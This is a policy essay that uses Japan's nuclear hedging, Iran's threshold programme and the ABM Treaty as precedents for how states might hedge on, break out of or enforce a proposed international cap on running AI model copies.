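A cap on AI copies would probably need an exit clause too, since few governments would sign without one. The notice period would protect the remaining parties only if it were longer than their own breakout time, meaning the time they need to match the party that leaves. Suppose the cap required three months' notice, as the NPT does, and the leaving party complied and was ready to start its extra copies on day 91. If the others needed 300 days from the notice to buy chips and build data centres, the leaver would have a head start of 210 days. If they needed only 60, they could be ready on the day the cap ended, and the leaver would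 gain very little.

North Korea expelled the inspectors and then gave one day's notice of its withdrawal. The length of the notice period hardly matters against a party that behaves like this. The outcome depends on whether the other parties can agree on a response and carry it out before the leaver completes its breakout. North Korea's first test came three years and nine months after its announcement, and even that was too little time for the Security Council. If a party withdrew from a cap on AI copies, the others might have only a weekend to respond.

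Allowing spare chips under a cap makes a sudden break easier, but without them three months' notice may be too short for the other parties to catch up with one that leaves.

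## Japan: a threshold state that has stayed within the limit

Japan could probably have built nuclear weapons at any time in the past few decades, but it has not. It belongs to the NPT and lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. It also owns about 44 tonnes of *separated plutonium* from reprocessing, far more than any other country without nuclear weapons. Japan has stayed within the limit that North Korea accepted and then broke, and has done so for half a century while keeping much of what it would need to break it.

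### Why states stop short

In the 1960s some analysts expected dozens of countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite mostly credits the United States, which made it attractive for other governments to drop or restrain their programmes. He describes hedging as a strategy between pursuing the bomb and abandoning the effort. Because a hedging government has not decided between the two, he thinks outsiders should above all try to gain time.

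Levite (2019) later argued in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that analysts often saw a desire for weapons where there was little or none, because they did not seriously consider other motives. Japan's case is ambiguous throughout because the same plant can be a hedge or an energy project.

The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes three kinds of hedger in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). A *technical hedger* faces no acute threat and develops technology that might be useful one day. An *insurance hedger* faces an acute threat and has a great power's formal promise of protection, but prepares to build a bomb in case that promise fails. A *hard hedger* faces a threat without a protector, and only a lack of domestic agreement keeps it from building a bomb. Japan is Narang's main example of an insurance hedger. In a favourable review, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, Shaw (2022)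 points out that Narang studied only states that had considered the bomb, so his theory cannot explain why most states never did.

A hedge can also be a bargaining tool. Volpe (2017) notes in *Atomic Leverage* that a state using its nuclear programme to win concessions has to convince others that it will build the bomb if they refuse and stop if they agree. The threat isn't believable if the state has too little capability, and the promise isn't believable if it has too much. Volpe finds that the best position is at about the point where a state becomes able to make plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. Japan used this kind of pressure during the Cold War, when its officials threatened to keep their civil nuclear programme free of restrictions unless the United States returned Okinawa.

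Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, argues that the ability to build nuclear weapons can deter an attack even if a state has not built any. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* he recalls a Yugoslav general who warned in 1977 that his country would build atomic bombs if anyone invaded it. A state can also threaten to retaliate later with a bomb it builds after the attack, or leave its rivals unsure whether it already has one. Fuhrmann thinks the effectiveness of these methods lies somewhere between what believers and sceptics claim. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), he added that adversaries tend to be friendlier to states with restrained programmes, while states that actively pursue weapons risk preventive strikes, a danger that Iran's hedging has since illustrated.

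If Volpe and Fuhrmann are right, hedging gives a state a reason to comply, because a state that uses the option loses much of what it gained from having it. In the payoff table for a cap on copies, this would raise the payoff of 3 a year that a party gets while both comply.

### How Japan kept the option open

In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had the government's legal office declare that Japan's constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defence. Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (2013), trace what followed.

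In 1965, the year after China's first nuclear test, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked the American defence secretary to promise that the United States would use nuclear weapons against China if war broke out, and received that assurance. Sato had at first favoured a Japanese bomb. He changed his mind after the United States firmly opposed the idea and secret government studies concluded that Japan would do best to rely on American protection. Some historians suspect that he had only ever wanted the guarantee.

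In 1967 Sato announced three principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. He privately called the principles "nonsense", and he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974. Japan signed the NPT in 1970, but an internal foreign ministry study had advised in 1969 that Japan should keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons whether or not it joined.

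Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, explained the purpose of this in a 1971 memo. He saw little military use for a Japanese bomb, because Japan was small and crowded and would lose more than it gained in any nuclear exchange, and because enemies would doubt that it would ever fire first or fire back. But he wanted Japan to be able to build nuclear weapons at any time, so that the United States would worry about their spread and keep protecting Japan. This is almost exactly what Narang calls insurance hedging.

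Japan did not ratify the NPT until 1976. It objected to the treaty's special treatment of the five nuclear powers. It also held out until the United States had given it much more freedom to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel, which would make it easier for Japan to break the treaty's limit.

Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, agrees that Japanese leaders kept the legal obstacles low, but finds that no government ever carried out hedging as a coherent national policy. Some evidence supports him. Japan gave up its M-V rocket in 2006 to save money, although some members of parliament wanted to keep it for its possible military use, and the plutonium piled up largely because plans to burn it in reactors failed. On the other hand, two defence ministers, one of them in office at the time, argued after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 that Japan should keep its nuclear industry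 partly as a latent deterrent. Japan has probably kept its option through a mixture of intention and inertia, and its neighbours have to plan for that option whatever the reason.

### The plutonium and its inspectors

Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that has every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. The official reason is energy, since reprocessing recovers usable fuel and reduces the volume of dangerous waste. Japan planned to use the recovered plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, and in *mixed-oxide fuel*, which combines plutonium with uranium for ordinary reactors. It has not used much of the plutonium in either.

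Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026).

| Where the plutonium was | End of 2024 (tonnes) | End of 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| Britain | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| France | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| Total | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium that year. The domestic stock grew because a French plant had turned 1.3 tonnes into fuel and shipped it to a Japanese power station. The total has hardly moved since the end of 2011, when it was 44.3 tonnes, even though Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy in 2018 of reducing it. Used fuel in Japan contains about 201 more tonnes of plutonium, but Japan would have to reprocess the fuel before anyone could make a weapon from it.

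Global Times' *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, estimates that Japan's plutonium stockpile is enough for about 5,500 warheads. That figure implies 8 kilograms per warhead and includes Japanese plutonium held in Britain and France, which neither country would be likely to hand over for a weapons programme. At the same rate, the plutonium in Japan would make about 1,200 warheads. This is still far more than Japan would need, so it is not restrained by a shortage of material.

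In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Its inspectors can rely on careful accounts. In 2025, for example, measurements at the reprocessing plants were 3.2 kilograms below the recorded amount, in a stock of nearly 3.8 tonnes. Measurement errors or powder sticking to equipment can cause small differences like this. The public has less information than the inspectors. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, Matsukubo complains that the Commission's published figures no longer show what each operator's plants hold.

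### How long breakout would take

Published estimates of Japan's breakout time range from six months or less to at least ten years, largely because they measure different things. The shortest estimates are for a single bomb, and the longest are for an arsenal that could survive a first strike. A secret government study in 2006 estimated that reaching trial production of a small warhead would take three to five years or more.

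Samuels and Schoff list what Japan would still lack if it decided to build nuclear weapons. It has no experience of warhead design, no suitable place to test and no system for commanding nuclear forces. It launches satellites, but its rockets are not built to re-enter the atmosphere and hit a target. To hide its weapons at sea, it would have to develop submarines that can fire ballistic missiles. Its plutonium comes from power reactors and is awkward to use in a bomb, so they think Japan would more likely enrich uranium. That would make the plutonium, the most visible part of the hedge, less important than it looks.

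### Why Japan has not built a bomb

Hughes points out that Japan's restraint fits both the view that American protection made a bomb unnecessary and the view that public revulsion made one impossible. Looking at when Japanese leaders raise the nuclear option helps to separate the two. If protection explains the restraint, they should raise it when threats grow or the American guarantee looks weaker, and drop it once the United States has reassured them.

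Japanese leaders have often raised the possibility of building nuclear weapons. Sato did so after China's first test, and Foreign Minister Taro Aso did so after North Korea's test of 9 October 2006. On 18 October the American secretary of state met Aso in Japan and reaffirmed her country's commitment to defend Japan. President Obama gave similar assurances after the North Korean tests of 2009 and 2013. However, a government that never meant to build a bomb could have said the same things to obtain the same promises. The United States has also never withdrawn its guarantee, so nobody has seen what Japan would do without it.

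The guarantee has become less visible, though. The United States kept nearly 3,000 nuclear weapons on land in Asia and the Pacific in the 1960s and removed the last of them in 1991. Japan did not respond by starting a weapons programme. From 2009 it took part in regular talks on American nuclear strategy, which gave it some influence over the forces protecting it. Hughes had already found that when threats grew, Japanese officials tried to strengthen the alliance and the NPT rather than look for a replacement.

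Public opinion in Japan is firmly against nuclear weapons, which must make building one politically harder. But for decades officials broke the third principle by letting American ships that might have been carrying nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a commentary for China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a Japanese foreign ministry panel that found a secret agreement allowing such visits. The secrecy suggests that officials feared the public's reaction. A weapons programme would be much harder to hide than a visiting ship, so public opposition probably does more to deter Japan from building a bomb than it did to prevent the port calls.

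The claim that dependence on trade and fuel restrained Japan is harder to test. Japanese leaders regarded a bomb as economically impracticable, and the American concessions on reprocessing before 1976 show how much Japan's nuclear industry needed foreign consent. But after Fukushima, Japan shut down its reactors, and only thirteen were running again by January 2026. A cut in uranium supplies would have hurt much less in those years, yet Japan still did not build a bomb, which is evidence against nuclear fuel as the decisive restraint. Fear of wider sanctions may still have restrained Japan, since it continued to depend on imported oil and gas and on export markets.

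Inspections give other countries evidence that Japan has not used its option to build nuclear weapons. Without that evidence, the promise that Volpe considers essential to a successful hedge would be much harder to believe. But inspections cannot explain Japan's restraint on their own, because a government willing to leave the NPT openly could ignore the inspectors, as North Korea did.

American protection is the best-supported explanation for why Japan has not built a bomb, with public opinion as a serious second restraint. This makes Japan more informative than North Korea about what happens when the temptation to break a limit grows. A bomb presumably became more valuable to Japan after China tested one, and again after North Korea did. Japan stayed within the limit both times because the United States kept renewing the benefits of doing so.

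### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has long objected to the third principle, the ban on letting nuclear weapons into Japan. According to Okaz's *بعد 81 عاماً على كارثة هيروشيما وناجازاكي.. اليابان أمام معضلة نووية جديدة* (2026), she wrote in a 2024 book that Japan should keep the bans on possessing and making nuclear weapons, but that the third ban could become an obstacle in an extreme crisis, since Japan expects American nuclear weapons to protect it.

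In November 2025 Tetsuo Saito, the leader of Komeito, which had recently left the ruling coalition, urged the prime minister in parliament to drop any plan to review the three non-nuclear principles. The government went ahead with an update of its three main security documents, due by the end of 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan May Consider Review of 3 Nonnuclear Principles* reported in January that some officials opposed any change. In June the junior coalition partner called for a "realistic review" of the third principle. From July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, repeatedly said that Japan should discuss nuclear policy without taboos.

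In Hiroshima on 6 August, Takaichi said that her government "firmly maintains as a policy direction" all three non-nuclear principles, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*, but she would not rule out a review. By November the leading proposal was to keep the principles as they stood but allow nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), which cited the Japanese agency Kyodo. The government also considered removing a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports. A former minister from Takaichi's party objected that the reference had never hindered exports and that deleting it could do more harm than good, according to UA.News' *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*. At the start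 of December the emergency exception was still under consideration.

Lu sees the exception as a first step towards a Japanese bomb, and notes that people close to Takaichi have said openly that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The proposal itself concerns American weapons under American control. It would bring Japan further under American protection, which is how Japan has usually responded to danger. It is also a clear example of erosion, because Japan would keep its three principles but the third would forbid much less.

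### What hedging would look like under a cap on copies

A party to a cap on copies could hedge by keeping spare chips idle, if the cap counted running copies and not hardware. It could store models it was not running, including one more capable than any in use. It could also fill its whole allowance with copies doing harmless work that it could later switch to something else.

Suppose a party may run 10,000 copies and uses 8,000 for customer service and 2,000 for AI research. If it moved them all to research, it would have five times as many research copies without breaking the cap. If it also had idle chips for another 5,000, it could break the cap and have seven and a half times the original number. Counting chips would deal with the idle ones, but not with the stored models or the change of work.

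The biggest difference between Japan and a party to a cap on AI copies is breakout time. Japan's is long because plutonium is only one part of a weapon, while a party with idle chips and stored models might need only a weekend. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, the US secretary of state took nine days to reassure Japan in person, which would be too slow under a cap.

Some of the restraints on Japan would have counterparts under a cap on AI copies. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so suppliers could threaten to stop selling to a party that broke the cap. Ending sales would take time to have an effect, because installed chips would keep running. More than three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is in Britain and France. A party to the cap could likewise keep its spare chips in another country, where the host could switch them off.

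Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, and they could count chips in much the same way. They would struggle to detect the copying of a stored model, because it leaves the original file unchanged. To find out what the permitted copies were working on, inspectors would have to examine work that companies and armies would want to keep private.

Of the restraints on Japan, American protection has the most evidence behind it, but only some parties to a limit on AI copies would have an equivalent. A country like Japan might accept a low cap if a stronger ally promised to use its own copies to defend it. The United States and China, whose defection would matter most, have no stronger ally to make that promise. Neither government would face anything like the opposition that Hiroshima and Nagasaki created in Japan, because no disaster on that scale has yet turned a public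 against running more copies of an AI system.

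## Iran: a threshold state under attack

Like Japan, Iran belongs to the NPT and has acquired much of what it would need to build a nuclear weapon. But no ally has promised to defend Iran, and it hid parts of its programme from inspectors. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026. In early December 2026 Iran had no known nuclear weapon and was still in the treaty, but inspectors had lost track of its most highly enriched uranium.

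### How far uranium is from a bomb

Officials usually use "breakout time" to mean the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a working weapon from that uranium would take at least some months more.

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and can't sustain one. *Enriching* uranium means raising the share of uranium-235. Iran does this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which separate out the heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent.

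A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To enrich the uranium to 60 per cent, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms. To go from there to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade, it has to remove only four more. This count ignores the uranium-235 that plants lose on the way, but the separative work unit, which engineers use to measure enrichment effort, gives much the same result. By that measure, uranium at 60 per cent has already had 98 or 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and uranium at 3.67 per cent has had nearly three-quarters.

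Enriching natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms, takes roughly 5,400 units of work. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year. The table shows breakout times calculated from these figures for just before the 2015 nuclear deal, under the deal, and just before the strikes of June 2025.

| | Centrifuges enriching | Stock to start from | Work left (units) | Calculated time | US government estimate |
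|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | About 10,000 | Tonnes of low-enriched uranium | 1,460 | 2 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the deal | 5,060 | 203 kg at 3.67% | 4,400 | 1 year | About a year |
| June 2025 | 5,060, for comparison | About 440 kg at 60% | 60 to 115 | 5 to 9 days | Probably under a week |

The last row understates what Iran could do, because by 2025 it had many more centrifuges than the deal allowed, and faster ones. Even with only the permitted machines, its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would have cut the breakout time from a year to about a week.

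### How the 2015 deal bought a year

Iran reached the deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. At the time, it had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them running, and about ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium. It agreed to enrich with no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, containing about 203 kilograms of uranium. Inspectors got wider access, and the other parties lifted or suspended many of their sanctions.

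The deal needed limits on both centrifuges and stock. By the same arithmetic, breakout would have taken about four months if the deal had cut only the centrifuges, and about six if it had cut only the stock and left 10,000 centrifuges running. A year gave other governments time to notice a breakout, argue about it and act.

The one-year breakout time was always meant to be temporary. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that it could shrink almost to zero by the deal's thirteenth year or soon after, once the limits began to expire. Supporters thought a decade's delay was worth having in itself, while opponents objected that the deal would eventually let Iran become a threshold state again with international approval.

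The deal also included an unusual mechanism, which diplomats call *snapback*, to get around the veto problem that had protected North Korea. If one of the parties complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto the continued suspension, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

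### After the United States left

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire, and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, so he did not have to give three months' notice or claim that extraordinary events had forced the withdrawal.

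The other parties stayed in the agreement, but the renewed American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, and European governments could not replace the lost trade. Iran kept within the limits for about a year, then from mid-2019 broke them one at a time, calling each step reversible. It resumed enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021, reduced inspectors' access in February, and began enriching to 60 per cent in April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel.

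Under the compliance condition, Iran had little left to lose later by breaking the deal, because the United States had already taken away most of the benefits of keeping it. North Korea's fuel oil shipments had also stopped before it left the NPT. But Iran stayed in the treaty and used its growing stock of enriched uranium to press for the sanctions relief it had lost.

According to the IAEA's quarterly reports, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from 17.7 kilograms in November 2021 to 182.3 in November 2024. Over the next seven months it more than doubled, to about 440 kilograms, the agency's last figure before the strikes as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms at this level could be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

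In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran probably needed less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. In the same assessment, the agency judged that Iran was almost certainly not building one.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The board judged that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

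The Iranian news site Tabnak has published *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which it presents as the full text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. According to this text, Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that no state could suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

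Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections in Cairo that September. But Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, which returned at the end of the month. In November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but Reuters reported in November 2026 that the IAEA still did not know exactly where the newly declared plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Grossi had said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. In June he referred only to a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

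Nobody outside Iran can therefore calculate its present breakout time with any confidence. There is no public evidence that Iran has hidden a group of 174 modern centrifuges, each doing five units of enrichment work a year. If it had, and could reach its 60 per cent enriched uranium, those machines could make enough material for a bomb in about four to seven weeks. Starting from low-enriched uranium, they would need about twenty months.

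The bombing may have lengthened Iran's breakout time by anywhere from weeks to years. The estimate before the attack was very short, but it was based on inspectors' measurements.

### War, referral and a debate about leaving

The second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, chose Mojtaba Khamenei to succeed him. Later that month members of parliament introduced a fast-track bill to leave the NPT, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

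A June agreement to end the war set aside sixty days to negotiate a final settlement. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that the period ended on 17 August without one. An American naval blockade, briefly lifted in June, had resumed by then.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that Iran had let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. Iran's ambassador replied that the attacks had made safe access impossible. The Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China called the referral legally baseless.

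They had also found a way around the snapback. They could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they rejected the legitimacy of the committee meant to oversee them and effectively blocked its work, according to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Governments can still fail to enforce a penalty that takes effect automatically.

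The referral gave supporters of withdrawal a new argument. On 20 September Hossein Ali Haji Deligani told parliament that a bill to leave the NPT was ready and needed only the speaker's approval to go to a full session. Mehr News Agency quotes him as saying that staying in the treaty had brought Iran nothing but harm. By October another member of parliament was claiming that colleagues had signed ten such proposals.

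On 12 November the Assembly of Experts joined in, calling it unavoidable to examine withdrawal, review defence doctrine and create "necessary deterrence capabilities", as translated in Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. The Assembly can remove the supreme leader, so its statement matters more than a backbencher's bill. But the Supreme National Security Council would decide the matter, and the leader would have the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

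The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said on 23 November that the ministry had received no notice of a decision to leave the treaty. Iran remained a party and considered itself bound, although it could not follow every procedure in wartime, according to Fakti.bg. The chairman of parliament's security committee promised to pass the necessary law quickly once the state had decided.

Nothing had changed by the first days of December. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that inspectors could not demand access to bombed sites while the IAEA refused to condemn the bombing. On 1 December the speaker of parliament called the situation "neither war nor peace" and threatened action if the blockade continued, according to Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026). President Trump said the same day that the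 United States no longer needed an agreement with Iran.

### Did hedging give Iran leverage?

Iran's enrichment programme won it concessions in the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States had once held that Iran should not enrich uranium at all, and the Security Council had ordered it to stop. The deal let Iran keep more than 5,000 centrifuges running and brought relief from sanctions. The six powers would probably not have offered these terms to a country with no enrichment programme to give up.

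Iran got much less for the larger programme it built after 2019. Talks in 2021 and 2022 came close to restoring the deal but failed, and the talks that began in April 2025 ended with Israel's attack. This would fit Volpe's finding that too much capability weakens a hedger's promise to stop. A country that can produce a bomb's worth of material in a week can resume almost as quickly after promising to stop. But the American government had changed too, and Trump left the deal when Iran's breakout time was still about a year, so excessive capability cannot explain that decision.

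Since the strikes, Iran has used its remaining secrets and its membership of the NPT as bargaining tools. President Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, told Al Jazeera that whether Iran left the treaty would depend on American behaviour. The blockade had not ended by December.

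Iran seemed to have more leverage over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. According to Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026), it offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States met seven conditions, with nuclear talks to follow. Meanwhile, prices in Iran in October were 89 per cent higher than a year earlier.

### Did hedging invite the attacks?

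The timing of the first attack suggests that Iran's nearness to a bomb helped prompt it. Israel and the United States first bombed Iran's nuclear sites when its breakout time had fallen from about a year to about a week and its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was growing faster than ever. Both governments justified the strikes by citing the danger of an Iranian bomb.

But the breakout time had been down to weeks for several years. Iran's ability to defend itself and retaliate had declined more recently. In 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Israel already had a reason to attack because of Iran's hedge, and this weakness gave it a good opportunity.

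Iran's breakout time is a weaker explanation for the second war than for the first. By February 2026 the main enrichment plants were destroyed or badly damaged. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that Grossi said in October there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its sites after either round of attacks. The attackers may have worried about the missing uranium, but they began by killing the supreme leader, which suggests they had aims beyond the nuclear programme.

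Japan has also hedged, and nobody has attacked it. Hedging seems to have been dangerous for Iran because Iran also had a record of concealment, powerful enemies and no protector. If a party to a cap on AI copies kept spare chips, others might therefore tolerate them or treat them as a threat, depending on who else was in the agreement.

### Does attack make withdrawal more attractive?

The attacks have certainly made withdrawal more popular. Supporters of the withdrawal bills cite them, and the Assembly of Experts cites the threat of further attacks. In late October Iran threatened to leave if American strikes resumed, according to Vesti.ru's *Иран пока не решил, выходить ли из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*. But officials were already threatening to leave before the 2015 deal. According to Joyner's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, they complained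 at the time that Iran was suffering sanctions, sabotage and the killing of its scientists and getting few of the treaty's benefits in return.

Joyner thought leaving the treaty had an obvious legal attraction for Iran. Outsiders could no longer call its programme a breach, and on his reading of the exit clause, only Iran could judge whether its reasons for leaving were good enough. Yet Iran was still a party almost eighteen months after the first strikes and nine months after the second war began, so it must see some drawback in leaving.

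Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's security committee, argued that Iran should withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once it has a nuclear weapon, since even debating withdrawal might bring further harm. He added that higher officials had given instructions not to leave, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). In *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, the former diplomat Mousavian opposes building a bomb at all. He also argues that a country that leaves the treaty and starts building one invites an attack before it can deter one.

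Iran also has to consider its friend Russia, which opposed the referral to the Security Council and does not want Iran to leave the treaty, as Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи* notes. Leaving would also gain Iran less than it seems to, because Iran already has much of the secrecy that withdrawal would bring. It keeps inspectors away from its most sensitive sites without giving its enemies the formal notice of withdrawal that North Korea gave.

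The attacks have therefore made a bomb look more useful and an open attempt to get one look more dangerous. That danger has kept Iran in the treaty so far, but it might not if Iran came to expect another attack whether it stayed or left.

### Who broke the bargain

Iran argues that it joined the NPT in 1970 and kept its obligations, but still suffered a military attack and the assassination of its scientists. Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026) reports that Baghaei made this argument in October. Iranian officials also say that inspecting bombed sites during a war would give the attackers information about what to bomb next.

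The United States and its European allies reply that a state cannot claim the protection of rules it refuses to follow. The American ambassador to the IAEA said in September that safeguards obligations "are not optional". The board had reported Iran to the Security Council once before, in 2006, for failing to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared activities. Iran enriched uranium far beyond what its power reactor needed, and since the strikes it has refused to account for the material.

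Iran was keeping to the limits of the 2015 deal when the United States left it, so its complaint of broken faith is hard to answer. Its claim to have fully honoured the NPT is much weaker, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach the day before the bombing began.

But that breach did not give Israel or the United States a right to bomb. The IAEA's remedy is to report a state to the Security Council, which can authorise force but had not authorised any. Israel is not a party to the NPT. Grossi has repeatedly told the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate the UN Charter and the agency's own statute, though he has not issued the condemnation that Iran wants. The NPT does not promise its members protection from attack, but many governments joined believing that accepting inspections would make them safer, and Iran's experience gives them some reason to doubt that.

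### Using force to keep a cap on copies

Governments might be tempted to treat an AI hedger as Israel and the United States treated Iran, and destroy its spare chips before it breaks the cap. The shorter the hedger's breakout time, the stronger the case for attacking before any breach, because proof of one might come too late.

Force might work better against data centres than it did against Iran in one respect, because each running copy of a model needs computing power. A small hidden plant could finish enriching uranium already at 60 per cent, but nobody could run a hundred thousand copies of a model on a few surviving chips. A trained model still resembles that uranium in that most of the expensive work is done. Its weights would fit in a suitcase, and bombing might not destroy every copy of the file. The owner could start again as soon as it found more chips, perhaps by renting them abroad.

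An attack would probably end inspections too. The inspectors' list of chips and their locations would also be a list of targets, so a party that expected to be bombed would have a strong reason to leave chips off it. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every year. Parties to a cap might need a similar promise before they let anyone count their chips.

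Force can also weaken the incentive to comply. In the invented example from the first section, each party gets 3 a year while both comply, or 10 once and then 1 a year if it defects. Suppose an attack reduces its victim's payoff by 10, and that breaking the cap would end the danger at once because the extra copies could defend their owner. A complying party that faces more than an 11 per cent chance of attack each year then does better by defecting. If the attack comes only after a breach, the threat gives the party more reason to comply. Force deters defection only when a party is safer complying than defecting, and Iran's leaders now have reason to wonder whether they are.

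Military enforcement like this would work only against weaker parties. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a disaster far worse than a broken cap. Smaller countries would notice that only they faced military enforcement, and might come to resent the cap as many NPT members resent their treaty.

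## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: reinterpretation, failed revision and exit

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their countries against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002. Neither party could safely attack the other or turn to a stronger ally, and the same would be true of the United States and China under a cap on AI copies.

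### What the treaty capped, and why

An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. The treaty banned nationwide defences but allowed each side two systems, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each.

Each government wanted the other to stay undefended because each relied on being able to retaliate. Suppose each side has 2,000 warheads, and one builds 300 interceptors that never miss. The interceptors would stop only 15 per cent of a full attack. But if that side struck first and destroyed 1,700 of the enemy's warheads, they could stop all 300 remaining. The enemy would then have a reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis. Extra missiles usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, so both sides could spend heavily and end up no safer.

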